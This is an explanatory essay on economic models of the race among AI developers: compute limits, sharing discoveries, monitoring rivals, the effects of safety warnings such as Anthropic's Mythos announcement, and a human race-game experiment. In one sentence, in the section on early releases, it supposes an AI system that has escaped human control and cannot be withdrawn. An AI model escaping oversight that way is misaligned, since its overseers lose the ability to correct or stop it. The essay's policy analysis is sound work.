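After 69 months of doubling, a developer that spends only 0.06% of its compute on capability research still uses over three times as much compute for it as a racing developer did at the start. If governments would accept a delay of at most a year, the best common rule would allow 7.7% and leave a 47% risk.

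The race is as fast as it is because developers compete for the prize and also count only a third of the danger they add, and each problem makes the other worse. If developers counted all the danger they added but still competed, the threshold would be 2.75% and the risk 33%. If they stopped competing but still undercounted the danger, the risk would be 12%.

### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a scenario in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the group behind *AI 2027*. The paper offers the numbers "for the sake of example", not as estimates. The group also guesses that a system of outside risk assessors could reduce the risk to 40%. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would achieve the same reduction, and used this to work out how quickly safety research reduces risk.

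He also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore shows how much a head start would have to matter for companies that understood the danger to still race at that speed. It can't show that competition is why real companies go as fast as they do.

The explanation is weaker if the risk is smaller. With a 25% risk at full speed, the value of a month for a racing developer is only 1.7%, so a much weaker contest is enough to keep it racing. If the risk is below about 12%, developers would spend more than half their compute on capability research even if speed had no effect on who won the prize. In surveys, AI researchers typically put the risk at 5 to 10%, though they weren't asked specifically about a full-speed race.

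### Safety audits without a speed limit

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because a company still gains as much as before from reaching AGI early.

Audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more for safety. If every developer had to use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if developers didn't respond by speeding up, raising their capability research from 50% of compute to 75%. They have less reason to wait because each month of delay prevents less harm once a race is safer. A common rule with the same share of compute for safety would bring the risk down to 4%.

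Restraint by one developer doesn't reduce the risk much either. If one developer alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk would be 57%. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds everyone. If the prize were smaller, rivals might speed up in response to a small cut by one developer.

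### Publishing every discovery at once

Complete sharing is the other way to slow the race in this model. If all three developers immediately publish everything they learn about making models more capable, they work from the same knowledge and reach AGI on the same day. Extra research cannot put any of them ahead, so each has a one-in-three chance of the prize however hard it works.

Sharing also changes how much of the danger a developer takes into account. When developers work separately, extra research at one of them makes only its own systems more dangerous. When they share everything, that research brings forward all three developers' systems. If one developer does enough extra research to bring everyone's arrival forward by a month, it gains 0.25% and the hazard rises by a full month's worth. The three would weigh the same gain against the same hazard if they decided together, so they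 stop at the same point as under a common rule.

Complete sharing therefore does more than take away the prize for speed, since it lowers average research to 0.06% of compute, while removing the contest alone leaves it at 0.33%. The model doesn't determine which developers do the research, so one could spend 0.18% and the other two nothing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that developers undervalue waiting because they see coming second as a threat to their existence. Under full sharing, no developer would come second, because every discovery would reach everyone at once.

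Sharing slows developers by an amount that depends on how dangerous they think a fast race is. The next table gives the pace developers would choose under complete sharing. The times in the last two rows, and the risk in the last row, follow from the model's formulas but do not appear in the paper.

| Risk at full speed (18 months) | Time taken with complete sharing | Risk with complete sharing |
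|---|---|---|
| 75% | 69 months | 6% |
| 25% | 48 months | 4% |
| 5% | 22 months | 4% |

At a 5% risk, sharing hardly slows anyone, because there is little danger to avoid. Sharing also doesn't slow developers if safety research makes no progress. Going slowly would then only prolong the exposure to danger, so developers would want to finish quickly whether or not they shared.

### Who would pay for the research

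The model ignores income from serving customers, so the only drawback of research for a developer is the danger it adds. Real research costs money, and publication makes it harder to earn that money back. Suppose an experiment costs $100 million and would be worth $60 million to each of three companies. The results would be worth $180 million in total, but if they are public, no company will pay for the experiment alone. Complete sharing might therefore slow research even more than the common rule would.

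The AI Futures Project proposes that companies spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25%, on safety research, and publish the code and results with few exceptions. A regulator would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, because many projects are both. The proposal therefore relies on sharing to discourage companies from using this compute for capability research, since they would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with all their competitors.

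The group acknowledges a weakness in the proposal. If companies have to publish their safety experiments, they may avoid using their best methods in them, and the results may then be of little use for understanding their most advanced systems. The group suggests starting with about 5% of compute and allowing companies to keep some details secret, such as the design of their models.

Full sharing might also mean fewer chips. Investors pay for data centres because they hope to profit from them, and they would probably pay for fewer if every discovery went straight to competitors. Gan leaves out this effect by assuming that compute grows at a set rate, whatever the developers do.

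### Three gaps in real sharing

Gan says real sharing falls short of his ideal in three ways: developers publish late, they keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

If developers can delay sharing their discoveries, some of the advantage of getting ahead returns. By the model's formula, a developer that keeps a discovery to itself long enough to arrive three months before its rivals has a 39% chance of the prize instead of 33%. With a six-month lead, its chance is 44%. Google DeepMind reportedly delayed some papers by six months. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that it is harder for two racing firms to keep to a safe pace if each can hide its latest capabilities until it releases them.

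Private research is a stronger temptation, because it is most useful to a developer when everyone else is going slowly. Suppose all three developers have slowed to the pace of the common rule, and one secretly gets a month ahead. Arriving early is worth about 2.75% to it, and it loses only a third of 0.25%, or about 0.08%, from the added danger. The gain is 33 times the loss, so developers would not keep their promises to publish everything unless somebody could check. The critic of open-source AGI in the 2010 exchange gave only a 20% chance that rules on sharing would be strict enough to prevent secret research.

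Foreign rivals could take the published discoveries and add secret work of their own. American companies might then slow down while a Chinese company kept going, using everything the Americans had learned. The AI Futures Project points out that slower American progress would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have less capable models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. But that is an argument for slowing down, and it is weaker if the American companies publish everything. If they shared their work only with one another, foreign rivals would learn less, but the companies would have to protect secrets known to thousands of people at several firms.

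### Why sharing can also make a race tighter

Bostrom's worry that openness tightens a race is about developers that share some of their work and compete using the rest, so it does not necessarily contradict this result. Sharing also makes teams more alike at the start in the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, but a team that then cuts its safety keeps the whole advantage, whereas developers in Gan's model can't keep any.

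Gan's formula for the prize includes both effects, although he focuses on developers that are level with each other. The next table applies the formula to one developer that is ahead of two others. It shows the percentage by which arriving a month earlier would raise each developer's expected reward, excluding the 0.25% gain from getting its money sooner.

| Leader's head start | Leader's gain from a month of extra speed | Each follower's gain |
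|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 12 months | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 24 months | 1.3% | 1.8% |

If a leader two years ahead publishes all its methods and everyone then works in secret, the gap closes and each developer gains more from speed. The leader's gain almost doubles, from 1.3% to 2.5%. This is the tighter race that Bostrom described. If all developers instead keep publishing everything immediately, the gain from speed falls to zero.

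Partial sharing can slow a race between level developers, but it may make little difference if it also closes a large gap. Suppose that whenever a developer gets a month ahead, its rivals learn enough to make up half a month. Each developer's gain from speed is then half as large. For three developers that start level, this is a clear improvement. With the contest half as decisive, the model gives a race of 29 months and a 49% risk. But if the same sharing also closes a two-year gap, the leader's gain from speed only falls from 1.3% to 1.25%, so it has about as much reason to hurry as before.

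The effect of closing a gap also depends on how the race is won. In Gan's model, a developer slightly behind has nearly as good a chance as the leader, because customers may prefer its product anyway. Closing a three-month gap therefore changes the leader's gain from speed by only about 1%. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, the team with the highest score always wins, so even a small lead can let a team be careful, and losing it can be dangerous.

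### When sharing brings in more competitors

Gan assumes that the number of developers stays the same when they start sharing, but open publication may bring in companies that couldn't have competed before. In his model, extra developers don't change the pace if everyone shares everything immediately, because the threshold is 0.25% for any number of developers. Without complete sharing, the risk rises from 53% with two developers to 75% with three and 81% with four.

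New competitors can cancel the benefit of partial sharing. If sharing halves the advantage of a head start, the threshold for three developers falls from 8.3% to 4.5%. But if the published work also attracts four more developers, the threshold rises to 8.5%, so each of the seven has slightly more reason to race than the original three had without sharing. These figures come from Gan's formula, with the size of the prize held constant.

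The formula also assumes that seven developers create no more total danger than three working at the same speed. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, each may go a little slower as the field grows, but something can go wrong in more places. Gan tried this for up to five developers and found that the total risk still rose.

In Gan's model, each new developer has its own compute, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount among all the companies. In their model, danger also rises with the number of companies, and above a critical number, reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

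Take the same payoffs as in the earlier example, 100 for winning and −200 for a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is d, the expected value of reaching AGI first is

100(1 − d) − 200d = 100 − 300d

Reaching AGI has a positive value as long as d is below one third. Suppose d is 20% with two companies and rises by 5 percentage points with each additional company. With four companies, d is 30% and reaching AGI is worth 10. With five, d is 35% and reaching AGI is worth −5, so the critical number of companies lies between four and five.

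Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer only when there are fewer companies than the critical number, and more dangerous when there are more. Shared discoveries may work like extra resources, since a company that can read about a rival's experiment doesn't have to spend resources repeating it. If so, sharing among two or three companies could make AGI arrive sooner and more safely, while sharing among ten would make it arrive sooner but less safely. Publishing to the whole world may also draw in enough newcomers to push the field past the critical number.

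Dziuda told UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. Having a small group of approved developers share with one another but not with the public would fit this advice. The researchers also think that a public project that put safety before speed could make private companies more careful, so an additional competitor isn't always bad.

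In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, newcomers attracted by open code would help, because competitors after the second make everyone less reckless.

### Similar systems and early releases

Shared code can also affect when companies release what they have built. Choi and colleagues studied two firms that each have a new AI system that may be unsafe. A firm can release its system now, or test it privately and release it later if the tests find nothing wrong. If a firm releases early and its system turns out to be safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other firm arrives.

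Suppose a safe system with the whole market earns 100 in each of two periods, an unsafe one costs its owner 100 in damages before it is withdrawn, and each system has a 56% chance of being unsafe. The expected return from releasing an untested system is then 44 − 56 = −12 in the first period. Suppose also that testing always finds a fault if there is one. The two firms would then earn the most in total if both waited to test their systems before releasing them.

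But if both systems are safe, a firm that released first later gets 80% of the market instead of 50%, which is worth 30 to it. Both are safe 19% of the time if the systems are unrelated, and 44% of the time if they share all their faults.

| Similarity of the two systems' risks | Chance that both are safe | Expected gain from releasing first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 19% | 5.8 | Both wait |
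| Halfway | 32% | 9.5 | Both wait or both rush |
| Identical | 44% | 13.2 | Both rush |

A firm that releases alone bears the whole expected loss of 12, so it releases only if it expects to gain more than 12. If its rival releases too, they split the market and the damages, so each loses only 6. In the middle row, a firm should therefore wait if its rival waits and rush if its rival rushes. Choi and his co-authors attribute such a rush to the fear of missing out.

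Firms are more likely to rush when their systems are similar, because a firm with a safe system is then more likely to face a rival that also has one. If the systems are unrelated, the rival's system will often fail its tests, and a firm that waited may still have the market to itself.

Companies that build on the same public code probably have more similar risks, which makes an early release more tempting. But Choi and colleagues also suggest that governments should support open models, because good free alternatives make it harder for the first firm to keep its customers. In the example, suppose shared code makes the risks identical but reduces the first firm's later market share from 80% to 60%. The gain from releasing first then falls to 4.4, and both firms wait. They would rush again if the first firm kept about 77% or more of the market.

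Similarity can also make firms wait for each other when tests are unreliable. If two systems have the same faults, a firm can learn whether its own is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. Suppose each system has a 60% chance of being unsafe, tests find only 75% of unsafe systems, and the first firm to release would keep 60% of the market. A firm that released alone could then expect a payoff of 4, while the firm that watched could expect 16. If both wait, each can expect about 7, so neither goes first, although together they would earn more if one did. This delay may be good for everyone else, who would suffer much of the harm from an unsafe release.

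In the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more damage. This assumption is realistic for a chatbot that runs on the firm's own computers, but not for open weights, which nobody can recall, or for a system that has escaped human control. In those cases, learning from a rival's release may come too late to help.

### When sharing changes the speed of a race

These models disagree less about sharing than their conclusions suggest, because each describes a different situation.

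| Situation | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|
| Every serious competitor publishes everything at once, and all believe that delay makes AGI much safer | Slows the race a great deal |
| Competitors are already level, and rivals quickly learn part of each new advance | Slows it somewhat, unless many newcomers join |
| A developer far ahead publishes its methods, and everyone then works in secret | Speeds it up |
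| Published work allows newcomers with plenty of compute to compete | Speeds it up in most of the models |
| Only developers that are behind publish, and the leaders already know what they publish | Hardly affects the leaders |
| Delay doesn't make AGI any safer | Doesn't slow it |

The race in December 2026 is closest to the case in which developers that are behind do most of the publishing. The three leading American companies are nearly level and keep their best methods secret. Moonshot or DeepSeek can reduce what the leaders earn by giving away a model almost as good as theirs, which may make a lead less valuable. But a leader that finds a better method can still keep it secret for months, so it has nearly as much reason to hurry as it would if nobody published.

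Complete sharing would have to include those leaders, and they have the most to lose from it. They would also need a way to check whether the others were holding something back. Companies that could check this might be able to enforce a common limit on speed instead, which in Gan's model slows them just as much without requiring them to share their discoveries.

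## What rivals learn about each other

Developers can keep to a common speed limit only if each can tell whether the others are obeying it. They need to know how capable each rival's newest system is, even if it is unreleased, but they don't need to see the rival's code. A developer can reveal how capable its system is without explaining how it built it, although the news alone may help rivals, as the announcement of o1 did.

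At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Fudenberg and Koh, who quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*, report that Dario Amodei agreed but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

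In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back without an enforceable agreement. Each firm can advance at any speed from 0 to 1 and can change its speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the most capable system that people know how to keep safe, rises at a fixed speed g, less than 1. Only while the leading firm is above the threshold do both firms risk a disaster, which would permanently end their profits. Racing means going at full speed, and pacing means staying level with the threshold.

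A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink as its rival becomes more capable, at a smaller rate β. In this example, α is 40% a year and β is 20% a year when firms go at full speed, and safety advances at half that speed. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 20% a year (40 − 20). If both keep pace with safety, profits grow by 10% a year (20 − 10). For simplicity, the hazard is the same however far the leader is above the threshold.

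| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Only racing | Racing adds 10 points of growth a year, which is more than the danger takes away |
| 10% to 20% a year | Racing or pacing | Both firms do better if both pace, but a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 20 points of growth |
| Above 20% a year | Only pacing | A firm that is ahead gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing |

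The general formulas for the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In the last row, the danger disappears when the leader drops back to the speed of the threshold and returns only if the rival catches up and goes past. If the hazard is high enough, this safe period is worth more to the leader than the growth it gives up.

The middle row is the stag hunt again. With a hazard of 15% and future profits discounted at 25% a year, pacing together is worth 6.7 years of current profits to each firm, and racing together is worth 5. But neither firm can get the better result by slowing down alone. The firms can keep pacing if each expects the other to respond to any burst of speed by racing from then on. This works only if each firm can see how fast the other is going.

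Firms can also wait too long to pause. With the same numbers, if two evenly matched firms are so far past the threshold that safety would take more than about 15 months to catch up, racing on is more profitable than pausing. A pause would stop their growth, while the systems they had already built would remain dangerous until safety caught up.

The firms in this model care only about their own profits. They would pace more readily if they also counted the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. The model also assumes that safety advances at the same speed no matter how much the firms spend on it, so it can't show whether firms that agreed to pace would neglect safety research.

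### Capabilities hidden until release

Developers use new models themselves before anybody outside hears of them, as Anthropic's staff did for six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview.

To study such delays, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only after a lag L. A firm that secretly starts to race therefore builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. It keeps this lead, and the extra profits, even if the rival races from then on, so a firm gains more by cheating when the lag is longer.

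The next table applies the paper's formula to the same two firms. It shows the longest lag at which they could still pace together.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 10.5% a year | 4 months |
| 11% a year | 8 months |
| 12% a year | 17 months |
| 15% a year | 4 years |

If the hazard is below 10%, the firms won't hold back, even if cheating would be noticed very quickly. At 20% or more, they can hold back however long it takes to notice cheating, because a firm wouldn't gain from cheating even if nobody ever noticed. Secrecy therefore matters most when the hazard is only just high enough to make restraint worthwhile.

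AI companies have been growing much faster than the firms in this example. If profits, danger and discounting all moved five times as fast, the longest lags would shrink to a fifth of their length. Six weeks of secrecy would then be too long in the first row, but not in the others.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research. They mention METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An evaluator could tell rivals how capable a model was without telling them how to build it.

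Better monitoring doesn't always help, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't restart, and its rival notices only after a random delay. The firm that stops first falls behind during the delay and is still in danger from its rival's progress. If rivals notice too slowly, both firms may race until there is a disaster.

The paper then considers firms that are unsure whether their rival would ever stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival would. In one of the paper's examples, if the rates are per year, two willing firms can both stop on an agreed date as long as a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to detect. If detection takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they can't, because each would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than seven months, one firm can stop first,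 since a willing rival will soon follow. Moderately good monitoring can therefore be worse than poor monitoring. An 8% chance is enough in this example because racing is extremely dangerous, with a hazard of 100% a year.

### What a warning gives away

Developers find it hard to warn people about a danger without also revealing their own progress. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The announcement warned people about a new kind of attack, but it also told competitors that Anthropic had a model able to carry one out.

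Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a game in which a laboratory that finds evidence of a danger can publish it or keep quiet. Publishing lets defenders prepare, but a rival also reads the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research, which would make an accident more likely. The warning proves only that the danger is real, but advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the rival infers that the laboratory may be ahead. An advanced laboratory loses more if the rival speeds up, because it has a valuable lead to protect.

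In Ding's example, 70% of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced. A rival gains by speeding up only if it is at least 60% sure that the laboratory it faces is advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory's payoff falls by 3 and any other laboratory's falls by 1. Preparing a report lowers a laboratory's payoff by between 0 and 12. Publishing raises it by 4, which includes a reward for reporting and the laboratory's own benefit from a lower risk of accidents.

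If the rival never sped up after a warning, every laboratory would publish when its cost was below 4. Advanced laboratories would then issue 70% of warnings, and the rival would want to speed up. If the rival always sped up, advanced laboratories would publish only when their cost was below 1, and other laboratories when theirs was below 3. Advanced laboratories would then issue only 44% of warnings, so the rival would not want to speed up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Advanced laboratories publish 18% of their dangerous findings and other laboratories publish 28%, and exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories.

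### Why paying for warnings can backfire

A larger reward leads more laboratories to publish warnings, with the largest proportional increase among advanced ones. If the rival didn't change its behaviour, more than 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories. The rival would then benefit from accelerating more often, and it does so until enough advanced laboratories keep quiet to bring the share back to 60%. Overall, laboratories publish more warnings, and the rival accelerates after a larger share of them.

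The next table uses Ding's numbers. The risk of an accident would be 3.6% if nobody could publish warnings. The last column shows how much warnings change that risk.

| Reward for reporting | Advanced laboratories that publish a dangerous finding | Others that do | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
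| 1.7 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

Without a reward, a laboratory publishes a warning only if it expects the warning to reduce accident risk by more than the rival's reaction increases it. Because an accident would hurt everyone in the model, voluntary warnings make everyone safer. A small reward can help further, since a laboratory doesn't consider what its rival would lose in an accident. But once the reward is above 4.2, laboratories publish so often, and their rivals react so often, that warnings do more harm than good.

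A regulator who studied only the published warnings would find this hard to notice. They would see more warnings, but the share from advanced laboratories stays at 60% in the first three rows. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential records of what laboratories found in their tests.

### Telling defenders but not rivals

A confidential channel, which lets a laboratory inform defenders without its rival finding out, works better than a large reward. Ding supposes that a public warning is worth 4 to the laboratory and a confidential report 3.75, because the confidential report reaches fewer defenders. An advanced laboratory therefore goes public only if it expects to lose at most 0.25 from the rival's reaction. It loses 3 each time the rival speeds up, so the rival can't react to more than about 8% of public warnings (0.25/3). If it reacted more often, every advanced laboratory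 would report confidentially, and the rival would have no reason to react to the remaining public warnings.

With this channel in place, the rival speeds up after 8% of public warnings instead of 61%. Advanced laboratories report 31% of their dangerous findings instead of 18%, and they make about a third of those reports confidentially. The reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points.

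These gains depend on keeping the reports from competitors, which may be difficult when the best defenders are also AI developers. Google, one of Anthropic's closest rivals, was a launch partner with access to Mythos Preview. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were also partners, and both companies build their own models.

### What followed the Mythos announcement

Defenders did respond to the warning. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Some of this increase probably came from spending rather than a better model, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, found only one minor flaw with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI was more confident about the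 model's ability to exploit flaws, which it put about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, especially at multi-stage attacks.

It is much less clear whether the announcement made rivals go faster. Sam Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing". A week later OpenAI expanded a programme that gives defenders access to its models, but the programme had existed since February, and helping defenders isn't the kind of acceleration Ding means. Ding says nobody can tell from public records whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

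Mythos also doesn't fit the model neatly, because in the model rivals have to infer progress from a warning. Anthropic said outright that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any AI model on a range of coding tests, so its competitors had little left to infer. A clearer sign that developers react to such news came in September, when OpenAI reported that it had started a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

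News of a lead can also make a rival give up if it thinks it can't catch up, as in some of the patent races that economists studied in the 1980s. Ding assumes that the lead is still small enough to be worth chasing, which seems reasonable when leads last only a few months.

### When it is dangerous to know a rival's capability

Armstrong and his co-authors, in whose model the highest score always wins, found that teams are usually safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, leave room for luck. If k is a state's capability minus the effort it puts into safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

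e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The number m, called decisiveness, determines how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52.5% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and almost always if m is 100.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are nearly level and both cut safety to get in front. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9, the first effect is stronger as long as m is below about 6, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own. Above 6, public knowledge is more dangerous.

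A little more luck in the race reduces the danger more when capabilities are public than when they are private, because the risk comes from different states. When everyone's capability is public, most of the risk comes from states that are nearly level. Luck quickly weakens their motive for cutting corners on safety because a tiny advantage no longer decides the race. When capabilities are private, most of the risk comes from weak states that take safety risks because they assume they are behind, and a little more luck hardly changes their behaviour.

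Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own long-range missiles. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented much of this build-up. But in October 1957 the Soviet Union openly proved its progress by launching the satellite Sputnik. The United States, which was close behind, sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. The researchers chose these cases to show how the two effects could work, so they don't test the theory.

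Decisiveness probably rises as a technology gets closer to completion, because luck matters less in the last steps than in the first. If so, developers could safely reveal their capabilities in the early years of a race, but doing so near the end would make the race more dangerous.

### Why a one-off race is different

This conclusion seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who want developers to reveal more, including what they have not yet released. The disagreement comes mainly from the rules of the games. In the models of Armstrong and his co-authors and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its level of safety once. A team can use information to judge whether cutting corners is likely to be worthwhile, but it can't see that a rival has just slowed down or punish a rival for speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's games, firms keep watching and responding to each other, so a firm can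 slow down on condition that its rival does too.

Emery-Xu and colleagues accept this point, noting that information may do more good when rivals can make agreements and adjust their behaviour to what they see. In the real race, developers make repeated choices, since they release new models every few months. But the last stretch could resemble a one-off race if AI-run research let a leader finish before anyone could respond.

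The effect of information also depends on what it is about. A leader has a reason to hurry if it learns that its rival is two weeks behind, but a reason to stop training larger models if it learns that its rival has stopped. An inspector could confirm that every developer was below an agreed limit without revealing who was closest to it. Developers would then have the information they need to keep an agreement, but would know less about when breaking it would benefit them.

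### Sharing only safety methods

A developer could also publish what it knows about making systems safe and keep the rest secret. Bostrom thought this kind of openness was probably good, and the AI Futures Project wants to require it. An accident at one company could harm all of them, so each has some interest in the others' safety. Volvo set a precedent among carmakers when it patented the three-point seat belt and let its competitors use it for free. The belt made their cars safer without helping them build faster ones.

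In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this could support restraint. If shared research made safety advance at three quarters of full speed instead of half, both cutoffs in the earlier example would halve, to 5% and 10%. At a hazard of 15%, racing would no longer be an equilibrium. The firms would also give up less by pacing, because they could advance faster without passing the threshold. But if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, racing always remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk, even when safety advances almost at full speed. Racing firms then pull ahead of safety so slowly that they are in little danger for a long time.

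Developers may also do too little of this research if they can use one another's. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a similar problem when the overall risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, because each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own care. When both sides' precautions count equally, the states' safety can fall by half if they know nothing about capabilities and see a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

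The main objection to sharing safety methods is that many of them also help rivals build better products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind of answer they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly to make AI systems do what people want. Five years later the method helped make ChatGPT useful enough to start a commercial boom, and OpenAI's competitors adopted it. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, if a shared discovery raised the firms' full speed by as much as it raised the speed of safety, the cutoffs wouldn't move, and firms would have as much reason to race as before.

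Sharing safety research could also bring a dangerous system into use sooner. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states use a technology before they know how to limit its risks. It finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Safety research that helped it catch up could remove that restraint. The leader might therefore prefer to ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the trailing state gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other kinds of discoveries.

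Developers can limit what rivals learn from them by choosing what to publish. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on the flaws its partners had repaired, and to help write recommendations on how companies should update their software. A competitor could learn little from the report or the recommendations about training a better model. Methods for controlling a model's behaviour are harder to separate from methods for making the model more capable.

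Even a method that only makes systems safer can encourage a race. Suppose it cuts the hazard in the example from 15% to 8% a year without raising the threshold. Racing is now the only equilibrium. If the firms had been pacing, their chance of a disaster within five years rises from zero to 33%. If they were already racing, it falls from 53% to 33%. Since today's developers are already racing, such a method would probably make them safer now, but could make it harder for them to agree to slow down later.

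## How people and companies behave when they fear falling behind

In most race models, a player that is behind or barely ahead has a reason to take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, reports an experiment in which people played such a race for money.

### The race game

The two researchers recruited 471 people online and paired them up as rival companies. 340 people finished, and the main analysis covers 338. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival chose. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest then won 100 points, or the two split them if they were tied. Players received a fixed £2 for about 20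 minutes, plus 2 pence per point.

A winner could still end up with nothing from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that differed between groups. In the group with a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

| Maximum risk | Players | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
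|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found practically no difference. They later added the 10% group, which was less careful by about a third of a standard deviation. However, 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age and sex.

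People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Those who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, each player gets 59 points if both always choose Safe. If one player chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and gets 110.4 points, provided the risk doesn't wipe them out. Even in the 90% group, one Unsafe choice in nine brings only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the expected score is about 99 points. Being slightly less careful than a careful rival therefore raises a player's expected score at every level of risk, much as it does for nearly level teams in Armstrong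 and his colleagues' model. But the rival can see this and do the same in the next round.

### Copying a rival and catching up

Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. The odds were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. Some of this increase may not be imitation, because two reckless players will keep choosing Unsafe whether or not they react to each other. When the researchers allowed for differences between pairs, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds by only a third for a player who had just chosen Safe, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

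The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 34%. This effect was only just significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out how players had started the race. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers found all these patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested again on new players.

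A simulation of players who copy successful strategies roughly reproduced the differences between groups, but it fitted best when success had very little influence on which strategies were copied. This only weakly supports the idea that the real players had worked out which strategies succeeded.

### From players to companies

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether competition makes people less careful than they would be alone. Only winners could lose their earnings, so a player who was certain to come second risked nothing by choosing Unsafe. That is one reason to expect more risk-taking from people who are behind. Nobody outside the game could be hurt, whereas a company that comes second in a real race can still cause an accident.

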